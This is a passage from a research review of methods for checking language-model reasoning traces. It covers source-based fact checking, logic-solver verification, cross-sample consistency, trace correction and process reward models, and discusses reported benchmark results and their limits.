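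The best of these models has only 770 million parameters. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

Splitting the claims first did not clearly help in this test. It raised GPT-4's result by 0.3 points and lowered the small model's by 1.4. However, the test supplied the documents, so splitting may still be useful for finding them.

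The test may also have been too easy in one respect. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, analyzed about 24,000 examples from the same collection and found that most required little more than locating a matching passage. In one example they give, MiniCheck-7B, a larger and later version, rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F. A smaller model, which wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, correctly accepted the claim, but its trace falsely stated that 100°C is equivalent to 100°F.

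### What changes when the text is a trace

These systems are designed for text whose writer stands by all of it. A trace also contains plans, guesses and corrections, and its later steps often depend on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues designed ReasonDiag for such text. GPT-5 labels what each sentence does, such as recalling a fact, computing something or expressing doubt. It separately identifies the sentences that contain a checkable claim, then lists the earlier steps that serve as premises for each. Loki searches for evidence on these sentences, and a logic solver tests whether each one follows from its premises.

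If the sources conflict or Loki finds none, ReasonDiag flags the step as a factual error. The researchers chose this rule to miss fewer errors, even though it raises more false alarms. They expect a person to review each flag, and the interface displays the evidence for and against the step.

They tested the system on the 13 traces mentioned above, which came from an existing collection called DeltaBench. Ten annotators shared the work of marking the errors. The researchers compared ReasonDiag with GPT-5 alone, using instructions from two earlier benchmarks. Precision is the share of flags that were right, and recall is the share of real errors that the method flagged:

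| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5, BIG-Bench instructions | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5, DeltaBench instructions | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

ReasonDiag found the most errors, but about seven in ten of its flags were wrong, and GPT-5 alone had a higher F1 score when given the BIG-Bench instructions. The DeltaBench instructions were a weak baseline because they were written for whole sections of a trace, not for sentences. The scores are averages over only 13 traces, and results varied widely between them. In one trace, ReasonDiag found every error, but its precision was 0.05. The scores combine the factual and logical checks, so we can't tell from them how well the search for evidence worked.

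When ReasonDiag wrongly flags an early step, it may also flag the steps that build on it, and these inherited flags made up 44.48% of all false alarms. In one case, the early step was the claim that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. This is true. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, which is 21 − 6, and both 21 and 6 are triangular. But the search had returned a related statement that wasn't equivalent, and Loki treated it as a refutation, which led to flags on 18 steps in a row.

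The annotators also marked errors that the model later corrected, so flagging the guess "maybe 25m" counts as a success. That makes sense when the goal is to examine the reasoning, but when the goal is only to learn whether the answer rests on a false claim, the flag is another false alarm and precision is probably even lower.

### "Not found" is not the same as "false"

The evidence from sources can support a claim, refute it (as the census release does with 39.53m for Texas), or leave it undecided. If the trace had also given the population of a small Texas town, and the search had returned nothing about it, that claim would be undecided, though it might well be true.

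Many checkers don't distinguish claims that the source contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. FActScore and MiniCheck both give the two kinds a single negative label. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator has three labels, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists them as supported, irrelevant and unsupported, so refuted and undecided claims still share a label. Jacovi and colleagues separate them in their collection of labeled traces, where annotators could mark a step as fully supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported by each passage.

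Min and colleagues checked what their "unsupported" label covered by sampling 30 facts with that label from Perplexity's biographies. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact. In seven, annotators inferred the error because Wikipedia should have mentioned the fact if it were true. For example, the biography of the actress Julia Faye listed the 1934 film "Cleopatra", but her Wikipedia page and the film's page didn't mention each other. Another three were labeling mistakes, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page. For example, Zamfir Arbore did work for the newspaper Românul, but only the newspaper's page mentioned it.

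Missing evidence is informative when a source would normally include the fact, as a film's page lists its cast. It is much less informative when the checker has looked in only one place or when few sources cover the subject.

The distinction between refuted and undecided claims also affects what a system can do next. The evidence that refutes a claim usually supplies a replacement, such as the census figure for Texas. An undecided claim has no such replacement, so the system can only search again, mark the claim as uncertain or drop it. If it prompts a model to correct the claim anyway, the model may replace a true statement with an invented one.

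Whether undecided claims are counted can change an overall score considerably. If a trace has six supported claims, one refuted and three undecided, 60% of its claims are supported. Leaving out the undecided ones raises the figure to 86%.

### Combining the verdicts

FActScore measures the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. This suits long answers whose facts are largely independent, such as a biography, which is still mostly useful if one date is wrong. But it favors short answers, because a model can score well by stating only a few safe facts. VeriScore corrects for this by also counting the supported claims in an answer, relative to the median for that type of question. This correction would not suit a trace, because the model shouldn't get credit for adding facts that the reasoning doesn't need. The comparison of Texas and California, for example, needs only two figures.

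Multiplying the step verdicts, as described earlier, is a weakest-step rule, since a single failed step fails the trace. Chern and colleagues applied the same rule to answers, counting a whole answer as false if it contained one false claim. The rule suits reasoning better than it suits answers, since one wrong premise can produce a wrong conclusion. Jacovi and colleagues make an exception for irrelevant steps, so a wrong area for Texas would not fail the trace, because the question is about population.

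A checker can also report the first error and stop. This gives a repair system a starting point and avoids judging later steps that depend on the mistake. But it can miss later errors that don't depend on the first. If California's figure were also wrong, the system would detect this only after correcting Texas's figure and checking the trace again.

The rules give different results for three versions of the example:

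| Trace | Factual claims supported | Weakest step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 39.53m, California 39.24m, so Texas is bigger | 1 of 2 | Fails | Step 1 |
| The same, after eight true facts about Texas | 9 of 10 | Fails | Step 9 |
| Texas 19.53m, California 39.24m, so California is bigger | 1 of 2 | Fails | Step 1 |

The second trace shows that true but useless facts can raise the share of supported claims without improving the answer. The first and third traces get identical results under every rule, although the false figure changes the answer only in the first. Links between steps, like those in ReasonDiag, don't distinguish these two traces either, because both conclusions depend on the false figure. The checker can tell them apart only by inserting the correct population and repeating the comparison.

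## How can a checker find steps that contradict each other or do not follow?

A source check tests each claim by itself, so it can't show whether one claim follows from another. In *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) give the example of a step that concludes Djokovic is a professional tennis player because all professional tennis players are athletes and Djokovic is an athlete. A search would confirm all three statements, but the inference is invalid, since by the same reasoning every sprinter would be a professional tennis player.

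A search can sometimes catch the result of a bad inference. If a trace gives the populations of Texas and California correctly but concludes that Texas has more people, census figures show that the conclusion is false. But many conclusions, such as whether a particular person qualifies for a benefit, appear in no source, so the checker has to test whether they follow from the earlier steps.

An early method checks each step against only the premises it cites. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model list the smallest set of premises that each step needed. The model then checked each step separately, from a prompt containing only the step and those premises, and ended its answer with "yes" or "no". This keeps irrelevant text from distracting the model. For the conclusion about Texas, the prompt would include the two populations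 but not the areas. But this is self-verification, so each verdict is only the model's opinion. Sadeddine and Suchanek describe the results of such checks with GPT-3 as mixed.

### Translating a trace into logic

A logic solver can replace that opinion with a proof, provided that something translates the trace into formulas. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, present a system that does this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, as the translator and a program called Z3 as the solver. The formulas are in first-order logic, a formal language for objects, their properties and the relations between them. The faulty trace about Texas could become:

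| Step | Formula |
|---|---|
| Texas has 29.53m people | pop(Texas) = 29.53 |
| California has 39.24m people | pop(California) = 39.24 |
| So Texas is bigger | pop(Texas) > pop(California) |

Let *K* be the formulas established so far and *F* the formula for the next step. The solver runs two tests. If *K* and *F* cannot all be true, the step contradicts what came before. If *K* and the negation of *F* cannot all be true, the step follows, written *K* ⊨ *F*. Here *K* contains the two populations, and 29.53 is not more than 39.24, so the conclusion contradicts *K*, whereas "So California is bigger" would follow from it.

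At the start *K* is empty, so the first population figure can't follow from it. When a step neither follows from *K* nor contradicts it, VeriCoT has the language model propose premises that would support the step, taken from the question, the supplied documents or common sense. The model translates these too, and the solver discards any that contradict *K*. If the step follows once the remaining premises are included, VeriCoT adds those premises and the step to *K*, and later steps can build on them. With the 2021 census release among the supplied documents, both population figures would enter *K* this way.

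Feng and colleagues illustrate common-sense premises with a boy called Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document states that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The trace claims that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. To support this, VeriCoT adds the premise that, for every person *x* and year *y*,

age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x).

The claim follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The next step in the trace is the rule that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. This rule follows from the one in the document because it is narrower, and the conclusion that Charlie qualifies also follows.

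The translator reuses existing terms such as birthYear where it can. If a step needs a new one, such as age, the model defines it and tries again, up to three times.

A step can fail in three ways:

- Contradiction: the established formulas rule the step out.
- Ungrounded: VeriCoT found no acceptable premises that would make the step follow.
- Untranslatable: the logic can't express the step, or the translation keeps producing syntax errors.

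These labels are not always accurate. "Charlie is at most 15" should be labeled "ungrounded", but Feng and colleagues write that it would count as a contradiction. The premise above only sets an upper limit of 18, and an age of 15 satisfies both. The solver would find a contradiction only if a premise also gave a minimum age above 15.

In another VeriCoT example, a puzzle about animals, one step in the trace was that no animal ate another except the mouse, which ate the tiger. The text also stated that the rabbit ate the dog, which refutes this step. VeriCoT still labeled the step "ungrounded" because it had not taken the sentence about the rabbit as a premise. "Ungrounded" therefore has the same ambiguity as "unsupported" in many source checkers.

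VeriCoT still adds an ungrounded step to *K* and judges later steps as if it were true. This avoids long runs of inherited flags like those in ReasonDiag, but a later step can pass even if it depends on an unsupported one. The whole trace passes only if every step does.

### What a pass predicts

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 400 ProofWriter questions, which concern small artificial worlds of facts and rules, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. The figures for failed traces below follow from the others:

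| Dataset | Traces that passed | Right answers, all traces | Right answers, passed | Right answers, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing the check was informative on ProofWriter, where the text contains everything a proof needs. On the other two sets, the gaps are about 4 and 8 points, and only about 86 and 56 traces passed, so chance could explain the gaps. Most traces that failed on those sets still had the right answer. The table reports only whether answers were right, so it doesn't show how many passing traces contained a bad inference.

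Almost all the passes depended on premises the language model had added. Without them, the pass rates were 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. People leave out obvious premises too, so a checker that supplied none would be of little use. But the added premises also need checking. VeriCoT does this with another language model call, which accepted 87–96% of the premises attributed to the question or documents and 84–93% of the common-sense ones.

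The verdicts helped models write traces that pass, but helped much less with getting the answers right. When a trace failed, the model received the verdicts, premises and formulas and rewrote the trace. Pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA.

Feng and colleagues also used traces from Claude to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Training on traces that had passed gave 51.1% accuracy on ProofWriter and 79.7% on BioASQ, compared with 47.3% and 78.5% for randomly chosen traces. They attribute the gain to the higher share of right answers among passed traces, so a filter that checked only the answers might have worked as well where the answers are known. Further training on pairs of passing and failing traces raised the pass rate by about four points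 on each dataset but changed accuracy by less than one point.

The 2026 conference version adds a reinforcement learning run of only four steps. Rewarding both a pass and a right answer gave 59.5% on ProofWriter and 77.6% on BioASQ, compared with 58.5% and 76.2% for rewarding the answer alone.

### Testing checkers on labeled steps

Researchers need steps with known labels to test whether a checker recognizes bad inferences. Jacovi and colleagues found that verifiers had particular trouble with logical correctness and contradictions. Sadeddine and Suchanek built a larger test for pure deduction, with 5,194 steps from 1,409 chains. They took some chains from existing collections of correct proofs and corrupted them by negating, replacing or deleting a statement. Language models wrote the others. The researchers marked whether each step was valid and, separately, whether its premises were grounded.

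The results below are for 606 steps that a Llama 3 model wrote for FOLIO, a set of logic problems in fairly natural language. About 67% of the steps were valid, so a checker that accepted everything would score 67% in the middle column:

| Checker | Accepted steps that were valid | Valid steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, judging directly | 74% | 89% |
| LINC | 87% | 55% |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 8B | 81% | 64% |
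| VANESSA, wording must match | 97% | 26% |

LINC has a language model translate whole sentences into logic and then runs a prover. VANESSA, designed by Sadeddine and Suchanek, uses grammar rules to find words such as "and" and "if", but leaves the basic statements between them untranslated. A language model judges whether one basic statement entails another, and a solver checks the remaining logic. In its strictest mode, VANESSA matches basic statements only if their wording is identical. Almost all the steps it accepts are then valid, but it rejects about three quarters of the valid steps because people and models rarely repeat a statement in exactly the same words.

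VANESSA wrongly accepted the Djokovic step. Its language model classified "Djokovic is an athlete" as entailing "Djokovic is a professional tennis player", probably because it had learned his profession in training. VeriCoT could make a similar error by adding "Djokovic is a professional tennis player" as a common-sense premise. A judge would have no reason to reject the premise, since it is true, so the step would pass even though the argument in the trace is invalid.

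In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if the premises include both "Texas is bigger" and "Texas is not bigger", a conventional solver will accept any conclusion. It will also accept "if all pigs can fly, the Earth goes around the Sun", since the second part is true. VANESSA's solver uses restricted rules that block both inferences. When the researchers used a conventional solver instead, the share of accepted steps that were valid fell from 81% to 69%, barely better than accepting everything. VeriCoT tries to prevent contradictions by rejecting premises that conflict with *K*.

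### Proving a statement the trace never made

Many translation errors are easy to notice. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) found that a small Qwen model's most common errors were unexpected symbols and relations with the wrong number of arguments. These errors stop the solver, so the system accepts fewer steps but doesn't accept a bad one. In Sadeddine and Suchanek's test, LINC failed to run on 24–30% of the FOLIO steps and about 45% of those from EntailmentBank, a set with more varied wording.

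A formula that is well formed but has the wrong meaning is more dangerous. The model discussed earlier read about "almost all" advances in genetic research and drew a conclusion about every advance. First-order logic has "all" and "some", but no "almost all". If the translator writes "all", the solver will correctly prove that the conclusion follows, but from a premise that the passage doesn't contain. Yu and colleagues warn that, in formal proofs generally, the translation may likewise silently repair a faulty statement before the proof begins.

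One of VeriCoT's published successes has a related flaw. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. In its trace, the model wrote that the pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and later that they let through large therapeutic molecules. VeriCoT added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons and reported a contradiction. The model then rewrote the trace around one kind of hemichannel, Cx43, and the new version passed.

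But the published formulas for the new version still conflict. Under these formulas, no molecule above 1,000 daltons can enter a hemichannel, Cx43 channels are hemichannels, every macromolecule can enter them, and every macromolecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons. Given that a Cx43 channel exists, all of this can be true only if there are no macromolecules. The solver doesn't detect the conflict because the rewrite removed the statement that had exposed it, and the new trace contains no statement that a macromolecule exists.

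Rewriting can also remove useful caution. In a tax case, VeriCoT could not translate a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", because its logic cannot express possibility. The model deleted the remark, and the trace passed.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that although VeriCoT can prove that the formulas follow from the premises it inferred, it can't guarantee that the premises are true or that the formulas match the text.

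### Comparing a trace with its answer and with other traces

A model can give an answer that contradicts its trace even when every step of the trace passes, as Qwen3-32B did when it argued for option C and answered D. A logic checker can catch this by treating the answer as one more step. In Charlie's case, the answer "Charlie does not qualify" would contradict the formulas before it. People recognize such mismatches easily. Two annotators who labeled 48 traces for Yu and colleagues agreed every time on whether the answer contradicted the trace, though it did so in only four traces. They agreed less well on which inferences were invalid.

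A checker can also run the model several times and look for disagreement, which requires neither sources nor a translation into logic. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, which compares a model's main response with five others sampled for the same question. In one example, a small DeepSeek model was asked for the home city of a company founded by Robert Smith. Three of the four responses shown answered New York, but their reasoning traces named different companies, including Ogilvy and Smith Barney. Comparing only the answers would have missed that the model was guessing.

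RACE first uses a small language model to condense each trace to the steps that lead to its answer. It then adds up four scores:

- Disagreement between traces: how strongly the sampled traces contradict each step of the main one.
- Disagreement between answers: how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings.
- Poor fit between trace and answers: how uncertain a language model is about the sampled answers after reading the main trace.
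- Discarded content: the share of names and other entities in the full main trace that are missing from its condensed version.

To compute the disagreement between traces, a classifier estimates the probability δ that a sampled trace Cᵢ contradicts step *j* of the main trace. RACE averages this over the *N* samples and weights each step by its importance to the answer, wⱼ:

S = Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/N) Σᵢ δ(step j, Cᵢ).

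A high total means the main answer is probably wrong. Wang and colleagues measured how well the total predicts wrong answers using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, RACE scored between 76.7% and 81.0% for seven reasoning models, while SINdex, which uses only the spread of answers, scored between 74.2% and 78.2%. RACE beat every existing method in 27 of 28 combinations of reasoning model and question set. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where three existing methods scored higher.

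Comparing traces with each other provided most of the information. In tests with five of the models on HotpotQA, that score alone reached 75.0–79.8%, and for one model it slightly beat all four scores combined. The score for how well the trace fits the answers reached only 67–69% by itself. It also doesn't directly test for the kind of mismatch that Qwen3-32B produced, because it compares the main trace with the sampled answers rather than with its own answer.

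RACE took about 49% longer than generating a single response, mostly because it generates extra samples. It estimates whether the answer is wrong, so it can help decide which answers need a closer check, but it doesn't identify the step to repair.

### A wrong trace can agree with itself

Yu and colleagues analyze a trace from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection with expert labels, in which the model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. Since 33 × 31 = 1023, the number 1024 leaves a remainder of 1, but the model wrote 29. It then introduced three more wrong remainders, used them in later products and answered 27. The correct answer is 3, because the four factors leave remainders of 1, 24, 27 and 30, whose product leaves 3.

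The answer matches the trace, so comparing the two reveals no error. A checker can find the faulty step by recalculating 1024 mod 33. Recalculating the whole product shows that 27 is wrong, even if the provider hides the trace.

Sampling more traces helps only if the model doesn't repeat its mistakes. Yu and colleagues call agreement weak evidence when the samples share a false premise. If a model has wrongly learned that Texas has 39.53m people, it may repeat the figure in every trace and conclude that Texas is bigger than California. RACE would find little disagreement, and a logic solver without the census release would find the inference valid.

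## Does correcting or choosing among finished traces give better answers?

A system can use a verifier's verdicts to correct a finished trace or to choose the best of several. Both methods usually give better answers than a single unchecked trace, but the verdicts often account for only part of the improvement. Correction may also give the model new text from a search, and both methods use more computation than writing one trace. To measure what the verdicts add, researchers have to compare the system with one that gets the same text and the same number of attempts without the verdicts, and few experiments match both.

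### Rewriting uncertain traces

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Verify-and-Edit*, presented an early system that corrects traces with search results. It used GPT-3 and had five stages:

1. The model writes five traces for the same question. If most of them agree on an answer, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes the trace whose answer has the most support.
2. For each sentence in that trace, the model writes a question that would check it.
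3. The system searches for each question and keeps the most relevant results.
4. The model answers the check question from those results, and its answer replaces the original sentence.
5. The model reads the rewritten trace and answers the original question again.

In one trace, the model wrote that the footballer John Nyskohus had played for a Norwegian team. The check question was "What team did John Nyskohus play for?", and the search returned Adelaide City, an Australian club.

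The wording of the check question affects whether its answer can be used to correct an error. Suppose the user asks who is married to the US president born on 4 August 1961, and the trace identifies this president as John Kennedy. Asking when Kennedy was born would expose the error but wouldn't supply the right name. The system therefore tries to ask which president was born on 4 August 1961.

The researchers tested the system on two sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and on Fever, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim. They used versions of HotpotQA and Fever with about equal numbers of questions that a GPT-3 model had got right and wrong, so the accuracies aren't typical of the full sets:

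| Source of the retrieved text | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vote over five traces) | 31.2% | 27.7% | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia search | 35.7% | 33.1% | 53.6% |
| Google search | 37.7% | 33.6% | 53.9% |
| Paragraphs supplied with the questions | 56.8% | 37.2% | – |

Voting over five traces did slightly worse on the multi-hop sets than writing one, so the four extra traces don't explain the gain there. The retrieved text clearly matters, because accuracy on HotpotQA rose by another 19 points when the system searched only a few supplied paragraphs that always included the necessary facts.

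Verdicts on individual claims can't explain the gain either, because the system doesn't make any. It judges only whether the traces disagree too much, and if they do, it rewrites every sentence of the uncertain trace, true or not. This check was useful, since accuracy fell when Zhao and colleagues also edited traces whose answers mostly agreed. Those answers were usually right already, and the edits introduced errors. But the researchers didn't test a model that received the same search results before answering, so we don't know whether rewriting the trace was necessary.

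Like RACE, the system also misses errors that all the traces share, and it returns those answers without searching.

### Answering check questions without seeing the draft

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B check its own finished answers. The model drafted an answer, wrote questions to check the draft, answered them and then revised the draft. It had no search or documents, so retrieved text can't explain the results.

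The researchers compared several ways of answering the check questions. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered them in one pass, with the draft still in the prompt. In the two-step version, it answered them from a new prompt that left out the draft. The factored version put each question in its own prompt, which left out both the draft and the model's other answers.

One task was to list people with a given profession who were born in a given city. In the drafts, 17% of the names were right. This rose to 29% with the joint version, 32% with the factored version and 36% with the two-step version. Hiding the draft therefore helped, but hiding the other answers as well didn't help further on this task. On a harder set of lists, the joint version reached 15%, and the other two reached 21% and 22%.

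Separating the check questions from the draft works because a model can often answer a question correctly on its own even when it gets the same fact wrong in a longer answer. The model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly, even though only 17% of the names in its lists were right. ChatGPT, for example, listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born. If the draft is in the context, the model tends to repeat the claim it is supposed to check. Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem because they contain the claim, and the model tends to agree with it. On the harder lists, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions.

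In biographies, the share of facts that Wikipedia supported rose from 55.9% in the drafts to 63.7% with the factored version, and to 71.4% when the model also compared each new answer with the draft in a separate prompt. Most of this gain came from deleting facts. The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Supported facts fell slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported ones halved. Deletion removed a larger share of the correct answers in the first set of lists, where the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

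The full method makes many more calls to the model than writing a draft, and Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test another way of using that computation. The two-step version gives the best evidence that the separation itself helps, since it needs only one more prompt than the joint version. The researchers tested lists, short answers and biographies, not reasoning traces, but a trace checker can use the same idea.

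GPT-3 and Llama 65B are long out of date, so these gains don't predict how much either method would help a current model.

### Retrying after a failed check

*CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) describes a system that checks the whole trace and starts again if the check fails. The system answers multiple-choice questions, many of which include images. One model writes search queries, and a second, with 11 billion parameters, reads the results and writes a trace with citations. Another component adds missing citations. A verifier with 32 billion parameters then checks whether the cited text supports each claim and whether the trace describes the images correctly.

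If the verifier finds a serious error, it returns the faulty claim, the type of error and what the evidence shows, and suggests a new search. The system then searches again and writes a new trace, with at most three attempts in total. Minor errors trigger a retry only if the verifier isn't highly confident in its verdict.

The researchers tested parts of the system on 1,000 questions from ScienceQA, a set that covers natural science, social science and language. The figure for the smaller verifier below follows from its reported gain:

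| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering model alone | 73.0% |
| With retrieved text | 70.4% |
| With retrieved text, an 8B verifier and retries | 74.7% |
| With retrieved text, a 32B verifier and retries | 87.1% |

Retrieved text alone didn't help, which the researchers attribute to distracting passages. Adding the large verifier raised accuracy by 16.7 points. They say this is because its rejections are more reliable, which leads to better searches.

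But the gain may simply come from using a larger model. The 32B verifier has about three times as many parameters as the model that writes the traces, and its output includes its own choice of answer. The paper describes cases where the verifier overrode a correct answer, so it can presumably override wrong ones too. The researchers didn't test how well the 32B model answers the questions by itself.

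Other results make it doubtful that good verdicts explain the whole gain. The large verifier's decisions to accept or reject a trace matched the researchers' automatic labels only 52.5% of the time, and its feedback met their standard in 27.4% of cases. Even with the full system, the retrieved evidence supported only 40.8% of the factual sentences in the traces, up from 31.8% without the verifier. Answer accuracy was much higher, so many right answers must have come with unsupported reasoning. A fairer test would have the 32B model answer the questions from the same retrieved text and include retries without feedback.

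### Choosing among several traces

Best-of-N selection scores N finished traces without changing them and returns the answer from the highest-scoring one. A majority vote over the same traces needs no scorer and is often more accurate than a single trace, so a scorer is worth using only if it picks correct answers more often than the vote does.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) separates the effect of choosing among traces from the effect of sampling more of them. Falcon-40B, an open model, wrote 40 traces per question and then rated their steps for relevance and consistency. On CommonsenseQA, a random trace was right 47.9% of the time, the trace most probable under the model 48.8%, and the trace with the best overall rating 56.8%. All three came from the same 40 traces, so the ratings must have helped. But on StrategyQA, another set of commonsense questions,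 the most probable trace was right 60.9% of the time and the top-rated one 57.2%.

A model can also learn to score steps from labeled examples. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model of this kind, called a process reward model, for mathematics. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first incorrect step in each solution. The researchers mainly chose solutions with wrong answers that the current version of the model scored highly, since the model must have missed at least one error in each. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the model's predicted probabilities that each step was correct.

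The process reward model chose a right answer for 72.9% of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. All three methods used the same 100 solutions per question, so extra samples can't explain the difference, and none retrieved any text. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but process labels also did better in a smaller experiment where the training solutions were the same.

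### Labels that record success instead of truth

Labels from people are expensive, so many later process reward models use labels made by sampling continuations. To label step *i*, a model continues the trace from that step N times and reaches the answers a₁, …, a_N. If a* is the right answer, the label is

yᵢ = (number of answers equal to a*) ÷ N.

This is a soft label. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches a*, and 0 otherwise. Neither label requires anyone to check whether the step is true.

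The method therefore gives a false step a low label only if the step changes the answer. If a trace begins "Texas has 19.53m people", nearly every continuation will give California's population as 39.24m and correctly conclude that California has more people, so the false figure gets a label close to 1. If the trace instead began "Texas has 39.53m people", most continuations would wrongly conclude that Texas has more people, so the label would be low.

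Multiple-choice questions make this worse. If a model guesses at random among four options, at least one of eight continuations will be right about 90% of the time, so almost any step gets a hard label of 1. Difficult questions cause the opposite error, where a true step gets a low label because the model can't finish the problem. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a scorer trained on these labels only estimates the chance that the model that wrote the continuations will reach the right answer from a given step.

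Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared scorers trained on three kinds of labels. They measured how well each scorer located the first error in a solution, using a test called ProcessBench, and how often it chose a right answer from eight solutions:

| Source of the labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench score | Right answers chosen |
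|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The scorer that was best at finding errors was the worst at choosing answers, although the differences in the last column are small. One reason is that best-of-N tests check only the final answer, so a scorer gets full credit for choosing a faulty solution that reaches the right answer and may lose credit for rejecting it. None of the three scorers beat a majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time.

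Most open scorers also missed errors in solutions with right answers. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, which was trained on sampled continuations, located 13.9% of these errors. Several others gave the final step their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mostly scoring the answer.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the training solutions where the sampled labels and a language model's judgment agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data. A small scorer trained on these solutions located 53.9% of the errors in solutions with right answers, and chose a right answer from eight solutions 67.6% of the time. A larger scorer reached 58.1% and 69.3%. An outcome reward model of the same size as the larger scorer chose a right answer 68.9% of the time, so scoring the steps added very little to answer accuracy. Even a perfect scorer would have reached only 74.7%,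 because none of the eight solutions was right for the remaining questions.

Researchers are still trying to correct errors in sampled labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) does this using the scorer's own confidence, and reports best-of-N accuracy 3.2–5.6% above its baselines.

### Judging steps against medical guidelines

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built a process reward model that uses retrieved documents to score medical traces. The documents come from clinical guidelines, textbooks, the medical reference library StatPearls and a collection on rare diseases.

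To create training labels, the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a question, its correct answer, a trace and the retrieved documents, and had it mark each step as correct or incorrect. The labeling cost about $20. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, to predict these labels without seeing the correct answer. A trace's score is the score of its lowest-scoring step.

One training question was about a woman with an overactive thyroid and double vision. The first two steps of a trace correctly described her symptoms and linked her bulging eyes to thyroid disease, but a later step wrongly blamed an overactive sympathetic nervous system. Few continuations from the first two steps reached the right answer, so those steps had sampled labels of 0 and 0.125. Given a document explaining the eye symptoms, Gemini marked the first two steps correct and the later one incorrect, as the medical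 experts did.

Another question was about excess amniotic fluid. One step in a trace gave a blockage called a posterior urethral valve as a possible cause, but according to a retrieved document, this blockage leads to too little fluid. Med-PRM's scores dropped sharply at that step, while a scorer trained on sampled labels still gave it a fairly high score.

The researchers also compared the labels with expert judgments on 180 steps. For harder questions, Gemini's labels had a correlation of 0.71 with the expert judgments, compared with 0.31–0.34 for the sampled labels. But the steps came from only six questions, and Gemini had access to the correct answers.

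The main test used seven sets of medical questions and 64 traces per question from Llama 3.1 8B. In a weighted vote, each trace's score counts toward its answer:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One trace | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 70.0% |
| Best trace, scorers trained on sampled labels | 67.5–69.0% |
| Best trace, Med-PRM | 72.4% |
| Weighted vote, scorers trained on sampled labels | 70.6–71.0% |
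| Weighted vote, Med-PRM | 72.7% |

Choosing the best trace with Med-PRM raised accuracy by 7.6 points over a single trace, but a majority vote without a verifier provided 5.3 of those points, and Med-PRM's scores added the other 2.4. This is more than the 1.1–1.4 points that Gekhman and colleagues gained in their simulation by requiring a trace's facts to be true, but the two experiments used different models and questions. The Med-PRM paper's headline gain of up to 13.5 points also includes the benefit of sampling many traces. With Meerkat-8B, a medical model, accuracy on one exam set rose from 66.7% for a single trace to 76.0% with a majority vote and 80.4% with a weighted vote.

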